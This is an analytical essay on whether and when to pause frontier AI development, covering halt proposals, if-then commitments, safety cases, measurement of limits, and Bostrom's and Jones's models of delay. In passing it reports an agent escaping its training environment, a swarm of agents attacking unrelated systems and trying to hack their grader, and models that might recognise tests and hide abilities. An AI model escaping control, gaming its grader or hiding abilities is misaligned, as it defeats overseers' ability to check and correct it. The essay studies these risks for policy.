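- **Enforcement.** The coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could go on to disrupt a forbidden project by other means.

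People could go on using existing models. The research ban is the most unusual term, and the researchers who proposed it say that such bans are normally a bad idea. They defend it with an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, the limit of 16 chips they proposed in November 2025 would have to fall to about five after one year to give the same protection, so it is already about three times too high. After three years, the limit would have to be less than one chip, and governments would have to monitor ordinary computers, which the researchers consider undesirable and perhaps impossible.

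Waiting weakens control in other ways. Chips spread to more places, and states may build secret facilities. Once a dangerous model exists, limits on training are no longer enough. Governments also have to control how people run models, which is more intrusive.

Humans' technical means of stopping AI are therefore probably greatest now, but their willingness to use them may still grow. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and they expect it to appear once leaders understand the danger. In the meantime, they would start with measures that build trust and transparency between states, and have the full agreement ready.

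### Stopping as a signal

Westover also argues that stopping now would be more convincing to rivals than promising to stop once AI becomes dangerous. Rivals have little reason to believe such a promise, because a company that intends to race can make it without giving anything up. Stopping now requires a sacrifice, so it shows that the company is serious. He also worries that a halt set for some unknown later moment would take people by surprise and leave too little time to reach an international agreement. Lifland applies the same logic to countries, arguing that an early pause in AI research would signal seriousness to China.

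The difficulty resembles Goldstein's two-round example, where the sides miss a good bargain because nobody can enforce the later concession. An early halt puts the concession first. But a signal convinces others only to the extent that the sender gives something up, and advocates of an early halt also stress how easily people could reverse it. A company that can restart next month shows its rivals little more than a willingness to lose a month's lead.

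Whether one company should stop alone is a separate dispute. Scott Alexander opposes this in *Against SURA* (2026), whose title uses his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", but he still ranks a global pause first. If that fails, he wants safety-minded companies to be ahead so that they can use their lead for alignment research just before superintelligence. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, adds that if the leading companies paused, those behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that racing ahead to be safe later is in practice the same as ordinary racing.

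Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a more limited step, in which one company stops its frontier training, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes if the others don't follow. Irving argues that a promise to pause if others join would be no easier to get from companies, because it would oblige them to act later on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, which companies seldom do. His proposal limits what a company loses if nobody follows, though it would achieve little in that case.

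### What to stop, and until when

Advocates of stopping now agree more on the urgency than on the terms. In *Stop!*, the technology investor Geoff Ralston (2026) appeals to researchers to stop developing self-improving AI and general superintelligence, while continuing with specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. Others want governments to act but disagree about what should happen if rivals refuse.

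| Advocate | What would stop | For how long | What would end the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and research toward superintelligence, worldwide | As long as necessary, potentially decades | Years of success in alignment research, agreement that the methods work, controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored project |
| Lifland | AI research and development, followed by a negotiated slowdown | Many years | High confidence in how to build dangerous AI safely, or China's determination to race regardless |
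| Westover | At first, the use of recent models for AI research, or most of the computing spent on it; later, an international ban | Until a science of safety exists | Knowledge of how to build powerful AI safely, or failure to agree a ban |
| Irving | One company's frontier training, perhaps with its smaller research on capabilities | No fixed term | Other developers' failure to pause |
| Ralston | Work on self-improving AI and general superintelligence | No fixed term | Clear evidence of safety |

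Grace wants dangerous AI stopped soon and would trust later generations to decide whether to restart it. Yudkowsky and Soares object to building superintelligence with current techniques and understanding, so for them a halt would have to last until the techniques and understanding had both changed.

Lifland would first pause AI research and development, then try very hard to negotiate either MIRI's agreement or the AI Futures Project's own international plan. He would resume only if China seemed set on racing regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing, while trying to slow China down. Westover calls this last resort sabotage. It would be preventive action in Van Evera's sense, by one state against another. The MIRI agreement could lead to something similar if sanctions failed to stop a forbidden project.

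### Whether the argument also applied in 2023

Most of these premises were also true in 2023. Nobody could predict dangerous capabilities, alignment was unsolved, and fewer chips were in circulation. The argument would therefore have recommended a halt then, and some campaigners did call for one at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Developers carried on, no catastrophe followed, and by 2026 AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

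Advocates of a halt can largely accept this. Scher and colleagues would rather set conservative limits than overshoot, and their ceiling is low enough to forbid new training on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. The fact that we have survived since 2023 is also weak evidence of safety, because most of the growth in capability is recent. According to Alexander, people in AI safety mostly thought before about 2023 that a global pause had little chance politically, so they prepared for a race instead of demanding a halt.

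Still, an argument that leads to the same conclusion every year isn't a reason to stop this year in particular. To justify stopping now, its supporters have to believe that the hazard rate is already high enough to outweigh the downsides of a halt. Decker denies this, seeing no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. Tom Davidson, another researcher, would prefer an international pause in two years to one now, because AI could by then help solve the problems the pause is meant to address. But if a halt takes years to negotiate, even someone who agrees with Decker that the next three years are safe has a reason to begin negotiating now.

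### What would count against it

Scher and colleagues would lift the halt after a long record of solved alignment problems and broad agreement on the methods, which would remove their main reason for stopping. Another year of more capable systems without a serious failure would not change their minds, because they expect the worst failures to come without warning.

These conditions are hard to reconcile with the premise about late evidence. During the halt, researchers could test their methods only on systems below the ceiling, while the MIRI researchers expect the hardest problems to appear far above it. If they are right, success on weak systems would prove little about superintelligence. Researchers would need either a theory that explains why a method keeps working as systems grow stronger, or permission to raise the ceiling in small steps and test at each one. The globally monitored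 project in the agreement could carry out those steps, but each would again carry some risk that nobody could measure beforehand.

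## The case for stopping at a warning sign

Supporters of triggers think developers should keep building AI until a system shows an ability named in advance, then stop until they have met stated conditions for resuming.

Stopping at a warning sign only works if the sign appears while people can still act on it, but the sign need not be very accurate. Suppose a six-month halt gives up six months of benefit and, if the danger is real, prevents a loss equal to 1,000 months of benefit. The halt is worthwhile whenever the chance of real danger is above 0.6%, so people should halt even for an alarm that is false 99 times in 100. This favors setting triggers low, though people who have halted for nothing several times may ignore the next alarm.

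### From conditional pauses to if-then commitments

In 2023, some campaigners wanted to ban any system more powerful than GPT-4, while some safety researchers preferred a conditional pause. Developers would stop improving a system once it reached a set level on standard tests, and would continue only after showing that the risk would not arise. One suggested test measured whether a system could copy itself and keep running without human help. The pause might begin when a system could do 80% of the subtasks this requires with 80% reliability.

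Supporters thought a later pause would give safety researchers stronger models to study. They thought it might also last longer, because clearer evidence of danger would make more people willing to pause, and that it would be easier to agree on, since nobody would have to stop anything they were already doing. Supporters conceded that a conditional rule is harder to explain than a flat ban and easier to game. The ease of agreement also has a drawback, given Westover's point about promises that require no sacrifice.

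Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, developed the idea in 2024 under the name "if-then commitments". Under these commitments, if a model gains a certain dangerous ability, then its developer must have certain safeguards in place. One of his examples is the ability to guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Such a commitment need not lead to a halt, because a developer with the safeguards ready can continue.

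Anthropic and OpenAI published policies of this kind in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), a critical survey, describes all three as voluntary pledges that each company writes, grades and can revise itself.

### One commitment from start to finish

Anthropic's 2025 policy shows in detail how such a commitment works. One of its thresholds concerned AI research, since a model that can do this work might start recursive self-improvement. In March 2025 the company split the threshold into two levels. The lower one was "the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work", as quoted from the company by AI for Less Suffering, a website that archives policy documents. The higher one was the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically.

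Anthropic fully assessed a new model if it had at least four times the effective computing power of the last model assessed. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more computing. Anthropic also ran a full assessment once six months of other improvements had built up. Staff tried to draw out everything the model could do, and they had to consider how much it might improve before the next assessment.

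Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to keep its existing safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold, which leaves the size of the margin to judgement. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about threefold in six months, so a margin of less than threefold could disappear between assessments six months apart.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the model was far enough from the threshold. If it was not, Anthropic had to protect the model better against theft and explain in writing how it had reduced the danger from a model with aims of its own. If those safeguards were not ready, the company had to find temporary ones. If that failed, it had to withdraw the model and pause training other models that were at least as capable. Work could resume once the required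 safeguards were in place.

The halt was therefore a last resort, several steps after the warning sign. At each step, the company that built the model also judged whether it was safe.

### Which thresholds still bind

The promise to pause appeared in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from the first version, in September 2023, through version 2.2, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI. Anthropic removed the commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0*, a study guide to the new version.

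Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) consists mainly of recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and rules for publishing risk reports, with an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors. The thresholds for AI research and for biological and chemical weapons still exist, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to both. But the company has dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals do. According to The AI Downside's survey, OpenAI has also added a clause that lets it lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model first.

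GovAI notes that these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. California's law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but they can change them, including the thresholds, if they publish their reasons.

Developers did stop some work in 2026. In September OpenAI suspended the training and testing of its strongest models, prompted by an agent's escape from its closed training environment rather than by a test score (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). In November Anthropic delayed the release of its latest frontier model by six weeks to improve its safeguards. Dario Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address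 security*, 2026).

These decisions show that a leading company can accept a delay even when it loses something by waiting. They are weaker evidence for triggers, because the companies judged for themselves when to stop and when to go on.

### Building the brakes first

Even a well-chosen trigger is useless if nobody can carry out the halt. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes for himself in the essay that makes this case most fully. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, names three "security factors" in developing AI:

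- Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely.
- Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development would be.
- Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

For a stopping trigger to work, people need risk evaluation to notice that they have reached it, restraint to stop, and safety progress to meet the conditions for restarting.

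Carlsmith thinks the case is strongest for gaining the option to stop, which he calls "building the brakes", before anyone knows whether to use it. He argues that in some realistic cases, humanity survives only if it slows AI development a great deal. Anyone who accepts this but opposes every form of restraint is in effect planning to die in those cases. It follows that people should prepare for a halt, though not that one is needed now. Preparing also requires much less sacrifice than halting.

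He is more hopeful about national laws than about international agreements, because solving coordination problems between companies is an ordinary task of government, but he is fairly pessimistic about both. He would make it illegal to proceed with a dangerous system until a neutral third party had certified its safety. A cautious company can also act alone by gaining a lead and using that time for safety work, but only for as long as the lead lasts.

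The problem is harder between countries, though perhaps less hard than people assume. Carlsmith uses invented numbers to show that the AI race may be a stag hunt, in which each side does best by matching the other. Many treat it instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Carlsmith's example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if both hold back.

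To see what follows, give extinction a value of 0, a world led by your country 1, a world led by the rival 0.5, and a shared order 0.75. If both countries race, each has an even chance of finishing first. The values to your country are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Your country holds back | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| Your country races | 0.50 | 0.35 |

A country should hold back if its rival does, and race if its rival races. If the rival sees its choices the same way, neither side has a reason to break a joint halt that it believes the other is keeping. A trigger that both have announced could help them stop at the same time.

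The result depends on how each side views the other. If a country valued a world led by its rival less than about a ninth as much as a world it led itself, it would race even against a rival that held back. Carlsmith points out that a government that doesn't believe in the danger would also race.

He also worries that international control might in practice concentrate power or let authoritarian states gain ground. Restarting would be difficult too, because countries that must approve each other's next step may have to share algorithms they would rather keep secret. He supports a large effort toward restraint, but accepts that the available forms of restraint could do more harm than good even while serious risk remains.

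### What to measure

In late 2026 the leading developers disagreed about which measurement a shared limit should use. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based on perplexity (a score for how well a model predicts text) and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives one possible milestone, a successor to the tools that monitor models by reading their written reasoning.

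A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its loss is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that came next, and its perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one eighth would have a loss of 3 and a perplexity of 8. Better models score lower on both. Stanciuc reports that the scores OpenAI published are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for the newest models. These figures must be losses, possibly in different units, since perplexity can't be lower than 1.

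Loss has some advantages as a trigger. Developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has also remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, backed the idea a week later. Their essay *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin notes that OpenAI did not propose a level for the first limit, anyone to check compliance or any penalty for a breach. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) was blunter in a commentary with the same title, calling the proposal a fancy way of saying there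 are no limits. His criticism is harsh about OpenAI's aim but fair about the present text, because developers can't know when to stop if the limit has no number.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected to basing a limit on loss. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant.

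Models with similar pretraining loss can differ greatly in capability. Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A limit based on loss alone would have treated them the same. Lorica also reports Anthropic's concerns that such a limit would give developers a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems, and that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

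*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) objects that developers could game the perplexity measure. For example, a company could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would appear very weak. Auditors would notice this trick, but might miss subtler ones.

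They share the concern that companies would keep finding better algorithms under the limit. That would create an overhang, a store of unused progress that a company could exploit quickly if the limit were lifted or broken. They still favour the proposal because extra time is valuable and people could amend a flawed standard later. This seems right as long as nobody treats the limit as sufficient, since they think further training of existing models might already be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

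One alternative is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a guide to the method, explains that the index places models and benchmarks on a single scale, so evaluators can score a model that has taken only some of the tests. The index captures gains from reinforcement learning, but evaluators can calculate it only once a model exists, and a model that hid its abilities would score too low.

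Governments can measure computing power before training begins. But Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had estimated. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) calls this very bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, since smaller clusters may soon be enough to train a dangerous model. The MIRI researchers' ceiling of 10^24 operations is a hundred times lower and would still cover models of that size, but a looser ceiling might not.

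Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, recommends using several kinds of rule in sequence: limits on inputs such as computing power, safety standards that developers must meet before they continue, and limits on how much progress they may make at a time. A regulator could similarly check computing power before a training run, loss during it, and capabilities afterwards. Officials would have to infer from these measures whether humans could still stop the system, since none shows it directly, and should leave a wide margin for error.

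### Safety cases and the cliff edge

Many proposals base the final decision on a safety case, a developer's structured argument that a system is safe enough to train or deploy. In the version Westover criticises, a company must convince outside auditors before deploying a model. If it fails, it halts development until it has addressed their concerns.

Westover compares this plan to driving toward a cliff and braking only near the edge. He adds that even a perfect test of whether a deployment would cause harm would not be enough, because thieves could steal a model that the company had decided not to release, or the methods for building it. Companies would also have a reason to release fewer models and to avoid tests in which a model might misbehave, so the public would know less about what AI can do.

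He also thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let progress continue. He expects them to approve dangerous models, and companies would carry on as before with the auditors' endorsement.

Anthropic's August risk report illustrates the difficulty. Part of its safety argument is that undetected severe misalignment is "very unlikely" to pervade the company's models. The evidence includes experience with earlier models, a study of the training process and an assessment of the models' behaviour. The report lists limitations, including that models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes and that important abilities may change suddenly with scale. An argument like this is useful because others can examine each step, but two careful auditors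 could reach opposite conclusions from it. Experience with weaker models is also least informative about the sudden changes that matter most.

Supporters of triggers can answer the point about the cliff by setting the trigger before a dangerous model is ready for release, far enough below the point of no return to allow for both lags. With a 9-month lag and the faster growth in the earlier example, that meant about 18% of the no-return level. A trigger based on general capability could also stop training and research, which would leave less to steal. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its October roadmap, accepts that rules against dangerous deployment may need an added rule on the speed of research.

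With an early trigger, a company also has to make its safety case before it can resume development. When auditors instead examine a finished model just before release, the company has already spent the money, and a model whose safety is in doubt tends to be approved. If development has already stopped at an agreed level, it stays stopped while doubts remain. The lack of a good method for proving safety then prolongs the halt instead of letting a dangerous model through.

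Stopping now also requires judgement, because somebody would have to decide when the science of safety that Westover is waiting for was good enough to end the halt. Without conditions agreed beforehand, the halt would last until political support ran out, or continue after the danger had passed. Westover lists halting for too long among the risks of pacing by safety cases, because an adversary might build powerful AI first.

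His point about pressure is harder to answer. Anthropic was among the companies most committed to the idea of pausing, yet it removed its promise to do so after less than two and a half years. Triggers would be firmer if a law set them and outside inspectors applied them, as Carlsmith suggests for safety standards. A company facing a rival's new model could not rewrite such a rule by itself, though legislators could still change it.

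## The case for stopping late

Some people who take the danger from AI seriously would let capability grow for now and save most of the delay for when very capable systems exist but developers have not yet released them widely. They argue that stopping early gives up benefits, including the lives that better medicine could save. They also think safety researchers can do more with each month of delay once they have powerful systems to study.

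### A risky operation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will die before long without it. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette, because a person can stay safe by refusing to play. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing. He considers only what is best for people now alive in this analysis.

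In Bostrom's simplest model, people either launch superintelligence now or never do. They have about 40 years left on average if they never launch it. If the launch goes well, Bostrom assumes everyone's yearly chance of death could stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which would give them about 1,400 years on average. If the launch has probability x of killing everyone, it gives people an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below 97%.

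The general rule also allows for the quality of life. Launching is better for people now alive if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly chances of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ measure how good life is before and after. If life afterwards were twice as good, the limit would rise from 97% to almost 99%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33%, or to 67% if life were also twice as good.

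The 97% therefore comes mostly from the 1,400 years, and it depends heavily on how future years are valued. Someone who discounts them at 3% a year, a rate Bostrom uses elsewhere in the paper, should accept a risk of at most 44%. The rule is also based only on the expected number of years lived. It would allow a launch that was certain to kill 96 people in every 100 if the other four lived for 1,400 years, because the average would be 56 years. Few people would agree to that, so even someone who cares only about those now alive has reason to doubt the rule.

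### How long to wait

People can also launch later, when research has made the system safer. Bostrom assumes that the risk of catastrophe at launch, P, falls by a fixed fraction each year, while people continue to die at a rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year. If r is the rate at which the risk falls, another year of research reduces it by about r × P. The cost is about m₀ × (1 − P), the chance that a person dies during the year and misses a launch that would have succeeded. Once the small chance of death after a launch is included, the two sides balance when

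P = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

People should wait while the risk is above this level and launch when it gets there. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the level is about 19%. Starting from a risk of 50%, it takes 9.4 years to reach it. Bostrom's formula gives these waiting times:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk of 20% | Starting risk of 50% | Starting risk of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
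| 10% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When safety research moves very fast, the risk soon falls far enough that nobody needs to wait long. When it moves very slowly, waiting lowers the risk so little that people are better off taking it while they are still alive. With a starting risk of 50%, the longest waits come when the risk falls by about 7 or 8% a year.

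These dates depend on the assumptions. A 3% discount rate makes distant years less valuable, so people should wait longer. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, it changes the advice from launching now to waiting 29 years. A better life after the launch favours launching sooner, but only up to a point, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it. Bostrom also considers that a person's thousandth year may be worth less to them than their fiftieth, which makes the recommended wait somewhat longer.

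The best date also differs between people. Those who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom thinks they should generally prefer an earlier launch. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore make the best date earlier. He finds it implausible that people who reach about 70 have had a full life and would gain little from more healthy years, as an opposing view holds. In a study he cites, more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

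A more basic problem is the death rate of 2.5% a year, which comes from dividing one by 40 years, as if people were equally likely to die at any age. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the people alive. Most people now alive are young enough to survive a delay of ten years. With 0.75% in the formula, a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year justifies a wait of about 20 years instead of 9.4. The justified wait is actually somewhat shorter, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but Bostrom's simplification still considerably overstates the harm of waiting.

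### A pause once the system exists

Safety research probably won't progress at a steady rate, so Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases. In the first, researchers have only weaker systems to study. The second begins when a system capable of superintelligence exists and people choose how long to delay its launch. He expects very rapid progress in the first few weeks or months of the second phase, because researchers can test the real system and use its abilities in their own work. Fast progress might continue for about a year and moderate progress for several more, after which the remaining problems would be very hard.

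This pattern favours a late pause. If the risk is falling by 10% a year, people should launch once it is below 19%. If it is falling by 90% a year, they should wait until it is about 1%. They would therefore launch a system with a 10% risk while progress was slow, but hold it back during the burst of progress after it was built. When that burst ends, further waiting is no longer worthwhile. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios hurrying through the first phase helps, and in most the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years.

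The burst of progress is a plausible assumption of the model. If the hardest problems needed years of theoretical work, having the finished system would help less, and there would be little reason to hurry towards it.

Bostrom also replaces the fixed launch date with a policy that depends on safety tests. People start by considering risks of 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% equally likely. They run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30% risk has a 30% chance of failing the test. The best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to continue safety work if it keeps failing. Safe systems then launch sooner, and dangerous ones later, than under any fixed date.

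These tests identify terrible systems quickly but are less informative about the rest. Leaving aside the safety work between tests, the average estimate of the risk falls from 50% to about 20% after one pass, 12% after two and 9% after three. The calculation also assumes that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. If such a system could recognise a test and behave well, as Irving fears, a pass would be much weaker evidence of safety.

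### Growth against the risk of extinction

AI could also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk that would justify. Suppose AI raises consumption by g a year and carries a yearly extinction risk of δ. If a year of life is worth v times a year's consumption, people should keep using the AI as long as δ × v is no more than g.

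Jones puts v at about 6 in the United States today, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. For illustration, he sets g at 10% and δ at 1%, so people should stop when v reaches 10. As people get richer, v rises because they value a year of life more relative to further consumption. How fast it rises depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

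| Curvature of utility (γ) | Years of use | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, people should stop immediately in all three cases, because v is already above the new limit of 5.

The results differ so much because wellbeing has an upper limit when γ is above 1, but not when γ is 1. With γ at 2, on a scale where death is 0 and average American life today is 6, even infinite wealth would raise wellbeing only to 7, so nobody should accept more than a one in seven chance of extinction to get it. With γ at 1, infinite wealth would be worth almost any risk. Economists commonly use both kinds of utility, and Jones doesn't claim to know which is right.

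His simple model also assumes that consumption stops growing once people switch the AI off. The American economy has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years without advanced AI, so the model overstates what people lose by stopping.

Jones's results are cautious, but he finds that large risks can be acceptable, even with γ at 2 or more, if AI also reduces deaths. People then gain the same thing they risk, years of life, and those gains don't lose value as quickly as extra consumption does. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mainly on longer lives and much less on greater wealth.

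It therefore matters whether longer lives require superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that a medical breakthrough could make a much later launch the best choice. He suggests that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, because fewer people would die during that wait than during a ten-year wait at present. Several proposals for an early halt exempt specialised AI of the kind used in biology, so the halt need not stop that work. The argument for continuing towards superintelligence becomes weaker the more these specialised systems can achieve.

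### If future generations count

Bostrom leaves future generations for later work and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. Including future generations changes the answer a great deal, because extinction would prevent every later life, while a delay of a few decades would do later generations little harm. Bostrom showed in 2003 that when future generations are counted, even very long delays can be best if they make extinction less likely.

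His timing formula shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that only humanity's survival counts, and that something other than AI has a 0.1% chance of destroying it each year. That chance then takes the place of the individual death rate as the cost of waiting. With a starting risk of 50%, the best waits become:

| Yearly fall in risk | Only people now alive count | Only humanity's survival counts |
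|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | 170 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 38 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 8.4 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 3.1 years |

The longest waits depend on safety research progressing for decades, which may not happen. But the two views differ most when research is slow, which is also when they differ on whether to wait at all.

Most people probably hold a mix of the two views. They care a lot about their own lives and those of people they know, and they also want humanity to continue. Suppose people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, they would wait about 20 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. Even modest concern for the future therefore considerably weakens the argument from lost lives.

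### Something to study

The second argument for stopping late is that early delays are mostly wasted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei says the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or significantly deceive and manipulate people. He compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He argues that current models can teach researchers a great deal about how to build AI well and what goes wrong when people don't. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

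Two developments persuaded Amodei to call for slower progress now. The first is that AI systems have been doing more of the work of building their successors, and he thinks progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. The second is the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

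He is probably right that researchers can learn more from today's models than from those of 2023, since models now show some of the failures researchers most want to understand. But people can use a delay for more than studying models. In 2023 governments could have begun to track chips, train inspectors and negotiate, all of which take years and need no advanced AI. His comparison with bacteria may also apply to the present. If superintelligence differs from today's models as much as they differ from those of 2023, much of what researchers learn now may not carry over.

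The argument also always favours waiting a little longer, because next year's models will be better to study than this year's. This will remain true until the last model that people can control. Amodei therefore needs his two observations about speed and misbehaviour to explain why the time to slow down has come.

Amodei still opposes a halt. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The first reason is a good one for not stopping alone, but it is a much weaker argument against a halt that China also observes. The third is his main disagreement with Lifland, who expects safe methods to take many years.

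Amodei wants developers to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. He also wants governments to coordinate limits on the speed of progress, first among democracies and then, as far as possible, with China. One of his proposed laws would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait.

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time such steps would gain. These are Lifland's median figures, with wide uncertainty:

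| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait required by law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland estimates the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model at only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. If these estimates are roughly right, the specific measures fall well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for. Most of that year or two would have to come from limits on speed that companies and governments have not yet agreed on. Lifland welcomes the waiting periods but wants longer ones.

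### Whether people could still stop

A late pause is only possible if people are still in control when it begins. Bostrom's model assumes they are, because the catastrophe can happen only when people decide to launch. In the model, people may die of ordinary causes while they study the finished system, but the system can't escape, and nobody can steal it or use it in secret. In practice, a company uses a new model internally long before a general release, often to help build the next one. Humans could therefore permanently lose control before anyone decides to launch.

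Suppose a system's risk at launch is 50% now and falls by 90% a year. In the original model, people would hold it back for 1.7 years and launch at a risk of about 1%. If the system also has a 1% chance each month of escaping control while they study it, the best pause shrinks to about 11 months and the total chance of catastrophe rises to about 16%, mostly from an escape during the pause. Pausing is still much better than launching at once. But the formula applies only to a system that already exists, and a large danger during the pause is also a reason not to build the system yet.

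Bostrom considers that the world might become more dangerous once superintelligence is close, for example if AI systems help people make biological weapons. He sees this as a reason to keep the pause short. That follows if the danger comes from systems that are already widespread and superintelligence would help contain it. If the danger comes from the paused system itself, it may be better to pause earlier, at a lower level of capability.

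Supporters of a late pause can reply that it is much easier to carry out than a government halt. A company can postpone its own release in a day, while an international ban takes years to negotiate. Bostrom finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive for this reason, since it needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he notes that the leader is now only a few months ahead. Many of the pauses in his tables are longer than that, so rivals would have to stop too.

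Alexander accepts this limit. In his fallback plan, safety-minded companies would pool their lead, use it for alignment research, and release their models just before their rivals overtook them. Two companies with a joint lead of two months would have two months for this research. He calls the plan dangerous and says they would have to get many subtle points right, but he can't think of a better one if the race goes on. His argument defends a late pause as the best remaining option, but doesn't show that it is better than an earlier pause that everybody observes.

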